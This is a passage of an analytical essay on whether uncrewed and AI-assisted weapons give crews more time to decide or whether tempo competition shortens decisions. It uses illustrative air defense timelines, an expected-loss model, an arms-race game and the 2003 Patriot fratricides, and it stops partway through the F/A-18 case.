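# Does removing human risk slow AI-assisted military decisions, or does competition speed them up?

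## The two claims and how decision time is measured

Armed forces increasingly fight with uncrewed systems, which are vehicles and weapon platforms with nobody aboard. Remote crews pilot some of them, and others run on their own software. Armed forces also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, propose targets and, in some air defense weapons, fire. Both changes bear on the old military problem of how long to wait before using force against a possible threat. Waiting allows a second look, which sometimes shows that the contact on the screen is an airliner or a friendly jet, but it can also let a real missile through.

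Governments and roboticists have argued that uncrewed systems make waiting easier. If an uncrewed system waits too long, its operators lose only equipment, so they can exercise tactical patience, deliberately delaying the use of force to learn more about a target or its surroundings. The rival claim is that tempo competition, in which each side gains by deciding and acting faster than the other, shortens the time for any decision, whether or not anyone on the deciding side is in danger.

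The two claims are compatible. The claim about human risk concerns how much a force loses with each second it waits, while the claim about competition concerns how much time it has to decide. A force may lose very little with each second of delay and still have almost no time to decide.

Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, makes both claims in neighboring paragraphs of *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. One is that autonomy lets a force complete the "kill chain" (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) much faster than people could, and that whoever completes it sooner has a significant advantage. The other is that uncrewed aircraft can usually circle for longer than crewed ones, which allows "all the time necessary to be sure" before anyone uses lethal force. The essay also quotes a list of humanitarian benefits from a UN meeting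 in Geneva, including a reduced need for immediate fire in self-defense.

This is consistent, since an aircraft circling over a suspected weapons store may have hours, while a ship under missile attack has seconds. Deptula's further argument, that speed itself saves lives because the faster side ends the war sooner, is more problematic. It holds if only one side speeds up. But Deptula also describes a "race for decision superiority" with Russia and China, and in a race both sides speed up, so the advantage may cancel out while the shorter decision times remain.

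The two claims conflict when they are treated as predictions about behavior. They differ on whether a force that can wait at less risk will do so, or will use that advantage to act faster. Definitions cannot settle this, but it helps to specify exactly what is being timed.

### How an air defense engagement runs

Decision time is easiest to measure in air defense, because decisions there have a visible starting point and a firm deadline. Automation is also most advanced and longest established there. At least 89 militaries operate air defense systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

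An engagement begins with detection, when a radar or another sensor picks up something that stands out from the background. Software then links successive radar returns into a track, a continually updated estimate of the object's position, speed and heading. Next, software or an operator classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and flight path with stored profiles and assigning it a label, such as aircraft, drone or cruise missile.

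The system can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct code is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a transponder can fail, a crew can load the wrong codes, and civilian aircraft do not carry the military codes.

A person or an automated system then decides whether to fire, based on the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a unit may fire. If the decision is to fire, the launcher sends out an interceptor, guided by radar or its own seeker. If this succeeds, the interceptor meets the target far enough away that the target does no harm.

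Software performs most of the steps before the decision and nearly all of them after launch. A person can intervene by relabeling the track, repeating the IFF query, calling another unit or civilian air traffic control, holding fire, or, with some interceptors, destroying the interceptor in flight. The early interventions matter more than they may appear to, because a wrong label at classification carries through every later step. An operator who sees a symbol marked "missile" decides how to respond as if the object were a missile. Such errors have brought down airliners and led to fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces (also called friendly fire), as when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

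### A worked timeline

Suppose a missile flies at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound. The defender's radar detects it at 30 kilometers, and the defender must hit it no closer than 5 kilometers. All the numbers are illustrative. The missile covers the 25 kilometers in between in about 83 seconds. Tracking takes 15 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 8, which leaves about 60 for deciding. As a formula:

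decision time = (detection range − minimum range) ÷ speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

The time available runs from detecting a contact to the last moment when acting would still work. In this case that moment is the last useful launch, 8 seconds before the missile reaches the 5-kilometer line, so the time available is 75 seconds. Tracking takes the first 15 seconds.

If the radar detects the same missile at 15 kilometers, perhaps because it flew low behind a hill, about 10 seconds remain to decide. Halving the detection range cuts the decision time by five-sixths because tracking and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. At roughly 12 kilometers, no time remains to decide.

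| Case | Missile's flight to the minimum range | Time available | Left for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at 30 km, 300 m/s | 83 s | 75 s | 60 s |
| Detected at 15 km, 300 m/s | 33 s | 25 s | 10 s |
| Detected at 30 km, 600 m/s | 42 s | 34 s | 19 s |
| Detected at 15 km, 300 m/s, tracking cut to 5 s | 33 s | 25 s | 20 s |
| Detected at 15 km, 300 m/s, minimum range cut to 2 km | 43 s | 35 s | 20 s |

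An attacker who competes on tempo changes the values in the second and third rows by using missiles that are harder to detect or faster. The attacker can also send several at once. If six missiles arrive together and one operator handles them one at a time, the comfortable 60 seconds become 10 seconds for each missile.

The fourth row shows the effect of better software. Cutting tracking time by 10 seconds doubles the time available for deciding. The formula does not determine whether the defender uses the extra 10 seconds to check the contact or fires 10 seconds sooner.

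The absence of a crew affects only the last row. The missile flies just as fast toward an empty ship, but the 5-kilometer limit is partly a choice about how much danger to accept. The owner of an empty ship might let the missile come to 2 kilometers, or decline to shoot at all and risk the hull. (For simplicity, the row keeps the interceptor's flight at 8 seconds, though it would be shorter.) Removing the crew can therefore allow more time to decide, but only if the owner accepts a greater chance of losing the ship.

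That reasoning depends on whom or what the launcher protects. The protected party is whoever or whatever is harmed if a real threat gets through. It may be the weapon's own crew, the rest of a ship's company, nearby troops, a base, a city, or an uncrewed vessel with nobody near it. Taking the crew off a launcher that guards a city makes the crew safer, but the city still has the same 5-kilometer limit and the same 60 seconds. The claim about patience is strongest where the crew was the only protected party, which is not the case in much of air defense. The passengers of an airliner mistaken for a bomber are a separate group. They are harmed if the launcher fires too soon, and they are in the same danger whether or not it has a crew.

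The same terms apply outside air defense, but different events end the time available. For an aircraft watching a building, that time ends when the target leaves, when fuel runs low, or when the people the target threatens can wait no longer.

### Levels of human control

How a person uses the remaining seconds depends on what the weapon requires of them. The usual American definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), generally known as Directive 3000.09.

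A weapon that needs human approval before firing is what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon system. It engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". A specific target group could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. Software may still find, identify and rank the targets, and even time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

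Under human supervision with a veto, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system and requires a design that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It is a type of autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated.

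Automatic mode is a setting in which a weapon engages targets unless a person intervenes. Deptula's examples include Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships for decades, and Israel's Iron Dome, which has a fully autonomous defensive mode. A person supervising a weapon in this mode can in principle veto an engagement. That veto may be real when the person has 60 seconds to assess one contact, but it is close to a formality when they have 10 seconds to assess six, even though the setting and the legal category are the same.

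The same hardware can often work in more than one of these ways. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to run autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires that they be used that way. Changing the policy or a switch setting would put them in a different category.

The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says this does not mean a human in the loop, a person who approves each engagement. A defense official cited in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* maintains that a human is always in the loop. The official may be describing current practice, but the directive does not require it.

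The directive's rules on senior review bear directly on the claim about patience, though they are thin evidence of how crews would behave because the review happens long before any engagement. Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that target materiel (equipment rather than people) are exempt if they defend crewed platforms or staffed installations by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks". They are also exempt if they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with no condition about the type of attack. On paper, the exemption is slightly easier to get for weapons that defend uncrewed ships than for those that defend crewed ones. The drafters evidently did not see the absence of people aboard as a reason to ask more of the humans in charge.

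The definitions and exemptions above come from the January 2023 text of the directive and may have changed since. President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on June 5, 2026, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to rewrite the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a rapid update could put US service members, allies and partners at risk. He asked what measures would reduce that risk if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators.

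### Time used and the quality of oversight

Time used is the part of the time available that people spend before they act. A crew that has 60 seconds to decide and fires after 20 has left 40 unused. That may be sensible if the contact is plainly a missile and another is on its way, or it may cause a disaster. Reports of a "split-second decision" often don't make clear whether the crew had only a moment to decide or had longer and didn't use it, and the two cases call for different remedies.

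A crew that uses all its time does not necessarily use it well. Oversight is a person's real ability to understand, question and stop a use of force, not just being asked to approve it. Bode and Watts break it down into understanding how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, knowing enough about the situation outside, and being able to scrutinize the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. They also include the possibility of aborting. Time matters to each of these, but an operator given more time still won't know about a software weakness that nobody mentioned in training. The US government resists the phrase "human control" but accepts much the same point in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), where it says that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment, if any.

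Bode and Watts argue that automation has moved air defense operators from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with roles that are both minimal and impossibly complex. One danger of such a role is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not report. An operator with this bias may approve a wrong label whether the decision takes 5 seconds or 50.

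### What each kind of evidence can show

Investigations of mistaken shootdowns are the most detailed source on decision time, because investigators often reconstruct an engagement second by second. But they are a biased sample, since militaries open inquiries when something has gone badly wrong and seldom report on a crew that looked twice and correctly held fire. If crews had less than a minute in nine of ten mistaken shootdowns, that would suggest haste causes error only if they were less often that rushed in correct engagements, and hardly anyone publishes figures for those. Bode and Watts catalogue 28 air defense systems, but the four cases they study closely are all failures. Such cases can show how an error happened and whether there was time to catch it, but not how often errors occur.

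Records of remote strikes come closer to a direct test of patience because the crews were in no personal danger. But these crews also had different rules and targets from pilots in the air, and often more time, so their safety may have little to do with why a strike was careful. Laboratory experiments can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, but the volunteers know that nobody will die. Wargames put experienced people in more complex situations, though they also know the stakes aren't real. Wargames are more useful for studying how players reason about the loss of a drone than for predicting what a government would do after one.

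Evidence on AI in current targeting is the most relevant but the least complete. Armed forces publicize how much faster they now work but rarely publish what their staff did with the time saved. Formal models contain no observations, but they can show what a rational commander would do under stated assumptions, including how much removing the crew should matter if nothing else changed.

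## A model of when to wait and when to fire

A crew with an unidentified contact on its screen can fire too soon and hit friendly forces, or wait too long and let a missile through. A simple model can represent the trade-off between these mistakes and separate the effect of removing a crew from the effect of facing a faster opponent. All its numbers are illustrative.

The model needs five quantities:

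- p is the chance that the contact is hostile.
- q is the chance that waiting reveals a friendly contact as friendly. (Civilians count as friends here.)
- C is the cost of hitting a friend.
- h is the chance that a hostile contact strikes during the wait.
- L is the loss if it does.

Waiting saves something only when the contact is a friend and the extra look shows it, which is worth (1 − p) × q × C on average. It costs something only when the contact is hostile and strikes in the meantime, at an average cost of p × h × L. So waiting pays when

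(1 − p) × q × C > p × h × L

This assumes that firing always stops a hostile contact. It also assumes that a crew that waits will then fire if no strike has come, unless the second look has identified a friend, and that the crew never mistakes an enemy for a friend.

Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.5, and C, the loss from hitting a friend, is 1, so that every other loss is a multiple of it. The expected benefit of waiting is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. If h is 0.25, the expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 0.25 × L, or 0.2L, so waiting is better than firing if L is below 0.5. If h is 1, meaning that a hostile contact is certain to strike during the wait, waiting is better only if L is below 0.125.

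A crew that knew exactly how much time it had could treat h as zero until the last useful moment to fire. Waiting until then would add no risk, so it would make no difference whether anyone was aboard. But crews rarely know the deadline that precisely. The contact may be an aircraft that will turn away or a missile 40 seconds away, so h partly reflects what the crew fears. Removing people from danger can change the decision only when waiting carries some such risk.

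### What an empty vehicle changes

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Georgia Tech roboticist Arkin lists six reasons why autonomous robots might one day treat civilians better than human soldiers do. The first is that a robot need not protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at. Its commander can sacrifice it if necessary, so it does not have to fire before finding out.

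In the model, taking people off a vehicle lowers L. Suppose a contact threatens only a vehicle and its crew, and the crew's lives count for 0.5 and the vehicle for 0.2. With the crew aboard, L is 0.7. At h = 0.25, waiting loses 0.14 and gains 0.1, so the crew should fire. Without the crew, L is 0.2 and waiting loses only 0.04, so a second look is worthwhile.

Some of Arkin's other reasons concern p and q. Better sensors would raise q. Robots might also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human habit under stress of fitting new information to what one already believes, which can badly distort estimates of p. An operator who believes p is 0.95 when it is really 0.8 will think waiting is worthwhile only if L is below about 0.105, when the correct threshold is 0.5 (again at h = 0.25). But software can cause the same error if it labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and the operator believes the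 label.

Arkin's evidence is mostly about misconduct. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, and the rate was higher among those who were angry. The survey doesn't show how often soldiers fire at something unidentified because they are afraid to wait. A lack of emotion isn't obviously a safeguard either. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, point out that systematic killing has long been associated with some of the darkest episodes in history.

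The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, makes a broader argument that includes remotely piloted systems. It argues that troops who come under fire and shoot back in self-defense have to act immediately, which leaves less time for precautions and puts civilians at greater risk. Remotely piloted aircraft or ground robots can scout ahead of a patrol and encounter an ambush or roadside bomb first. They can also keep troops farther from the enemy, which the paper says allows "tactical patience". These measures lower L for the patrol and probably h as well.

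The working paper also describes equipment for finding out who is shooting. One radar tracks incoming shells back to the weapon that fired them, and an acoustic system called Boomerang locates the source of gunfire in less than a second. Both help troops avoid shooting at the wrong building, which raises q in the model. The paper also mentions C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Such defenses can give commanders more time to consider their response, because the next salvo is less likely to kill anyone.

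All of this is plausible, but the United States gives examples of equipment and no figures for civilian casualties. The paper was also part of a case against banning such technology. It shows that uncrewed systems can let units wait longer before firing, but not that units have done so.

Distance can also make identification harder. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood gives a version of the argument in which the robot moves toward the danger. A soldier who is unsure whether a young man is carrying a weapon for a fight or cleaning it cannot reasonably be expected to walk up and check, but a robot can "simply get closer". That raises q, but it probably raises h too, because a robot at close range is easier to hit. Staying back lowers q and probably h. The claim about patience is strongest when a force can accept losing the robot it sends in close and its people stay well back.

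The argument weakens when the crew is not the only party being protected. In the table below, the vehicle and crew have the same values as before, and a city has a value of 5. The benefit of waiting is 0.10 in every row, so waiting is better only where the loss from waiting is less than 0.10.

| What the contact threatens | L | Cost of waiting at h = 0.25 | Cost of waiting at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
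| Crewed vehicle, nobody nearby | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Same vehicle without its crew | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Crewed launcher and the city it guards | 5.7 | 1.14 | 4.56 |
| Same launcher without its crew | 5.2 | 1.04 | 4.16 |

Waiting is the better choice in only one of the eight cases, the empty vehicle facing the slower threat. With a crew, the launcher that guards the city should wait only if h is below about 2.2 percent, and removing the crew raises that threshold only to 2.4 percent.

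### What a fast opponent changes

The argument from competition usually starts with John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) takes its diagram of this "OODA loop" from Boyd's "The essence of winning and losing". Each action changes the situation that the other side must observe, so a side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that has already passed.

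A faster opponent raises h for a crew deciding whether to look again, because more can happen during the same ten seconds. In the table, waiting is worthwhile for the empty vehicle at h = 0.25. At h = 1, the loss from waiting is 0.16 and waiting is no longer worthwhile, even though L is still only 0.2.

Scharre (2016), then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* why speed is also dangerous to the side that has it. The danger is the damage a weapon can do after it starts to fail and before a person corrects it. That damage is limited if the weapon stops for approval after each engagement, but not if it keeps firing until somebody intervenes. If such a weapon fires every 5 seconds and its operator needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, it can make about four mistakes in that time.

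Competition makes such failures harder to foresee, because rivals don't share their software and so can't test how their systems will interact. Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. An automated program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it. Researchers still disagreed about the causes when Scharre wrote, but by most accounts automated trading at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges have since added automatic trading halts. War has no arbiter to call "time out", Scharre notes, and a person who must approve each shot is the nearest equivalent.

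That person needs enough time to be useful. In a footnote, Scharre compares missile defense to chess. Teams of people and computers once played better than computers alone, but when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human added nothing and could introduce errors. Scharre expected the time a human needs to contribute to lengthen as computers improved. This is worrying because 60 seconds was comfortable for a crew in the earlier timeline. But a chess program already has all the information about the board, while an air defense operator can call air traffic control and learn something the radar cannot detect. So q need not fall to zero just because the computer is quicker.

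Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, apply the argument to an imagined crisis between two states with swarms of autonomous weapons deployed close to each other. Control software would have to respond to signs of attack within a split second, because the side that hesitated could lose its swarm before using it. A glint of sunlight that resembled a rocket flame might be enough to start the shooting. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, but people had time to check them because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer fear that faster weapons would leave no time for such checks.

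Neither swarm in this scenario carries people, yet both sides are in a hurry. Each side needs its swarm to fight, and losing it could mean losing the war, so L can be high even for an uncrewed force. This is the strongest challenge to the claim about patience, although the evidence for it is indirect. Altmann and Sauer reason from Cold War history and from automated markets, including a case in which two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. They also say the escalation they describe would not occur against an opponent without such weapons.

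Political scientist Michael Horowitz made a related argument in "When Speed Kills" (2019). GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the subject, says autonomous weapons could affect deterrence because they may operate faster and may leave people with less control over choices in battle. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz observes that a country fighting at machine speed can win faster but can also lose faster. A government that fears a sudden defeat has reason to act early. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that fear of fast conventional war could push nuclear states toward launching on warning, before any weapon has landed, or toward giving commanders advance authority to launch.

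*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and might lead states to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI, though it also says delegation could make decisions more rational. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a contrasting 2019 proposal by Lowther and McGiffin, who argued that the United States might need an automated nuclear response because hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave so little time to decide.

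Faster decisions may also be worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that the speed of events could reduce the person in charge to clicking "accept, accept, accept". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that automation bias is strongest in the same conditions that make autonomy useful. In the model, a person who approves everything has a q of zero, so waiting for their approval adds delay and catches no mistakes. That makes it easy to argue for removing the person altogether.

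### Holding fire altogether

The inequality compares firing now with waiting and then firing. An owner who can accept the loss can also choose not to fire at all. Suppose a hostile contact is certain to strike if nobody stops it. The expected loss is then p × L from holding fire and (1 − p) × C from firing at once. With p at 0.8 and C at 1, holding fire has the lower expected loss whenever L is below 0.25, however fast the opponent is.

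For the empty vehicle, with L at 0.2, the average costs are:

| Choice | h = 0.25 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wait, then fire unless the contact proves friendly | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Hold fire altogether | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The best choice is to look again when facing the slower threat and to accept the possible loss of the vehicle when facing the faster one.

In general, waiting has a lower expected loss than firing now when L is below (1 − p)qC ÷ (ph), and a lower expected loss than holding fire when L is above (1 − p)(1 − q)C ÷ (p(1 − h)). Whatever the value of L, both conditions can be true only if q is greater than h. Waiting can therefore be the best of the three choices only if another look is more likely to clear a friend than an enemy is to strike during it.

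So the claim about human risk covers two kinds of restraint. A force can use an empty vehicle to gain time for checking, or it can decide that the vehicle isn't worth killing for. If the opponent is fast enough, there is no time to gain, but the force can still decide not to kill. Wood reaches a similar conclusion from the law of war, which forbids unnecessary harm: if robots can take so much risk, there is little reason for them to kill. But the calculation covers only one strike. An enemy that destroys an empty vehicle may go on to attack something else, which would make the total loss larger than the vehicle.

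### A race between two forces

So far h has been a fixed property of the opponent. But the opponent chooses how fast to be, perhaps partly in response to what the other side does. The simplest model of this is a game in which each side decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build a slow force that keeps time for human decisions or a fast one that does not. The first number in each cell is one's own payoff, and higher is better.

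| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **We are slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We are fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival is slow, being fast gives 4 instead of 3. If the rival is fast, being fast gives 2 instead of 1. Each side therefore chooses to be fast, and both get 2, though both would get 3 if both were slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that applies game theory to AI safety, includes a scenario of the same form, in which a defense minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous strike drones. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show that real ministers follow it.

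There is some evidence that officials think this way. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except against things faster than human reactions, such as cyberattacks. But Work added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. The pressure to compete can arise before a competitor has delegated that authority. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that fear of an adversary's use of AI may speed up the use of AI in operational and strategic decisions more than real advances in capability do.

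In this game, removing crews would not make it stable for both sides to stay slow. It could make being slow less harmful, because a surprise attack would destroy machines instead of people. If the payoff for being slow against a fast rival rose from 1 to 1.5, neither side would have reason to slow down, since being fast would still yield 2. If it rose to 2.5, a side facing a fast rival would do better to stay slow. But a side facing a slow rival would still do better to speed up, so the stable outcome would be one fast force and one slow one.

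The race does not always end badly, because its assumptions often do not hold. Being the only fast side may be worth less than 4. Scharre warns that a fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking friendly forces until it ran out of ammunition. If such accidents cut the payoff for being fast alone to 2.5, neither side would gain by speeding up when both were slow. Each would still need to trust the other to stay slow, since being slow against a fast rival would remain the worst result. Horowitz makes the related point that armed forces, out of self-interest, want weapons that work and that they control.

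Rivals also meet more than once. Suppose both sides stay slow until one speeds up, after which both stay fast permanently. The side that speeds up first gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Staying slow is then at least as good for each side if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But this works only if each side can tell when the other has sped up. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical from outside, and that an owner could change the software back minutes after an inspection. They suggest tamper-resistant records of what operators and weapons did, which would help investigators after an incident but would not reveal a rival's settings in advance.

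Nuclear strategy offers a more hopeful example. A state with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so it loses less by waiting to find out whether a warning is real. Horowitz expects states confident of this ability to be less willing to take risks with AI, and suggests that more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Horowitz says there is too little experience so far to test this prediction, but it fits the model well. The ability to survive a mistake and still respond makes patience possible, and removing a crew provides only part of that ability.

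### What the model leaves out

The model considers one encounter at a time, but having no crew at risk may lead to more encounters. Altmann and Sauer argue that keeping soldiers out of danger lowers the political risk of using force, especially in democracies. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, make the same argument and add that it applies even if each war harms fewer civilians, because there may be more wars. With the figures used above, firing at once hits a friend in 20 percent of encounters, and waiting cuts this to 10 percent. If removing the crew more than doubles the number of encounters, an uncrewed force that waits hits more friends in total than a crewed force that fires at once. Whether drones do lower the barrier to using force is an empirical question that can't be settled with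 this model.

An empty vehicle is not necessarily expendable either. Wood concedes that the money spent replacing an expensive machine could have helped people elsewhere, and that keeping a robot out of enemy hands may have value, though arguably not as much as a human life. Much depends on the machine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the maker of the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed combat aircraft, prices it at $2 million to $5 million, less than some missiles. An owner might reasonably give up such an aircraft rather than risk an airliner to save it. Horowitz discusses the other extreme, uncrewed submarines and bombers that would carry nuclear weapons. Losing one of those could alarm a government far more than losing a crewed patrol boat.

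The most important omission may be that the race treats speed as a single choice between fast and slow, when a force can detect and track quickly and still decide slowly. Horowitz argues that recognizing a missile launch faster could give leaders time to think, and so reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. Shooting quickly can also reduce the pressure to respond hastily. Scharre describes how C-RAM automatically tracks incoming rounds and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, while a person confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round. That person has to decide quickly, but once the gun has stopped the rocket, the base has less need to fire back immediately at the place it came from, which may be a village.

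As with the faster tracking software in the earlier timeline, the extra time raises q only if the crew spends it checking. A commander may prefer to use it to engage more targets.

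## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air and missile defense system in which a small crew in a control station operates a radar and launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. On March 22, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that its software had labeled an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions). On April 2, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after operators saw what they took for a ballistic missile. An anti-radiation missile threatens the battery and its crew, while a ballistic missile usually threatens what the battery is defending, so the two cases give some idea of when removing the crew might have helped.

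### How the Patriot classifies and fires

Patriot software identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, even though a missing reply is weak evidence that an object is a missile.

Patriot can run in automatic mode or in a semi-automatic mode that needs an operator's approval for each engagement. In either mode, a person can abort the interceptor in flight.

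In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where it was reasonable to let the computer run the battle. Patriot works lower down, in busier and more ambiguous airspace, where software is much more likely to mislabel a track. Yet its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

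When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for people to handle each step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down. Hawley thinks this success made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper in 1992 on the risks of automated air defense and says his warnings had no effect.

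### The Tornado

The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq at 2:48 a.m. local time. As it began its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

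The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the interceptor hit the jet at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

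IFF had failed on both the battery and the Tornado. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault. The board's best explanation was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board believed this made the accident more likely, though if the power had failed, the Tornado might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

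The crew also had limited information about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely on its own, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The board concluded that with more information about the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

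It is less clear who or what gave the final command. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person authorized it. Hawley links both shootdowns to automatic mode and describes units staying in that mode after the Tornado incident, which suggests that they were already using it. Either way, the battery fired without approval from headquarters.

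The sources also give two very different figures for the decision time. The British board found that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, puts the decision at less than 10 seconds. The British figure deserves more weight as a measure of the time available, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. The crew may have had about a minute and used less than 10 seconds of it, but that is a guess.

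The difference matters because the board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the crew did have a minute, they needed permission and a reason to wait more than they needed extra time. Their training had given them neither permission nor a reason, since the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

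US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'* reports that a British coroner called the deaths "entirely avoidable". Both can be right, because the crew followed their rules and the board listed those rules among the causes.

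### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, some commanders left the Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to allow a second look. Nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Eleven days later, this arrangement contributed to the death of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars or from another source produced a false ballistic missile track.

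The tactical director at the battalion's command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and detected White's jet.

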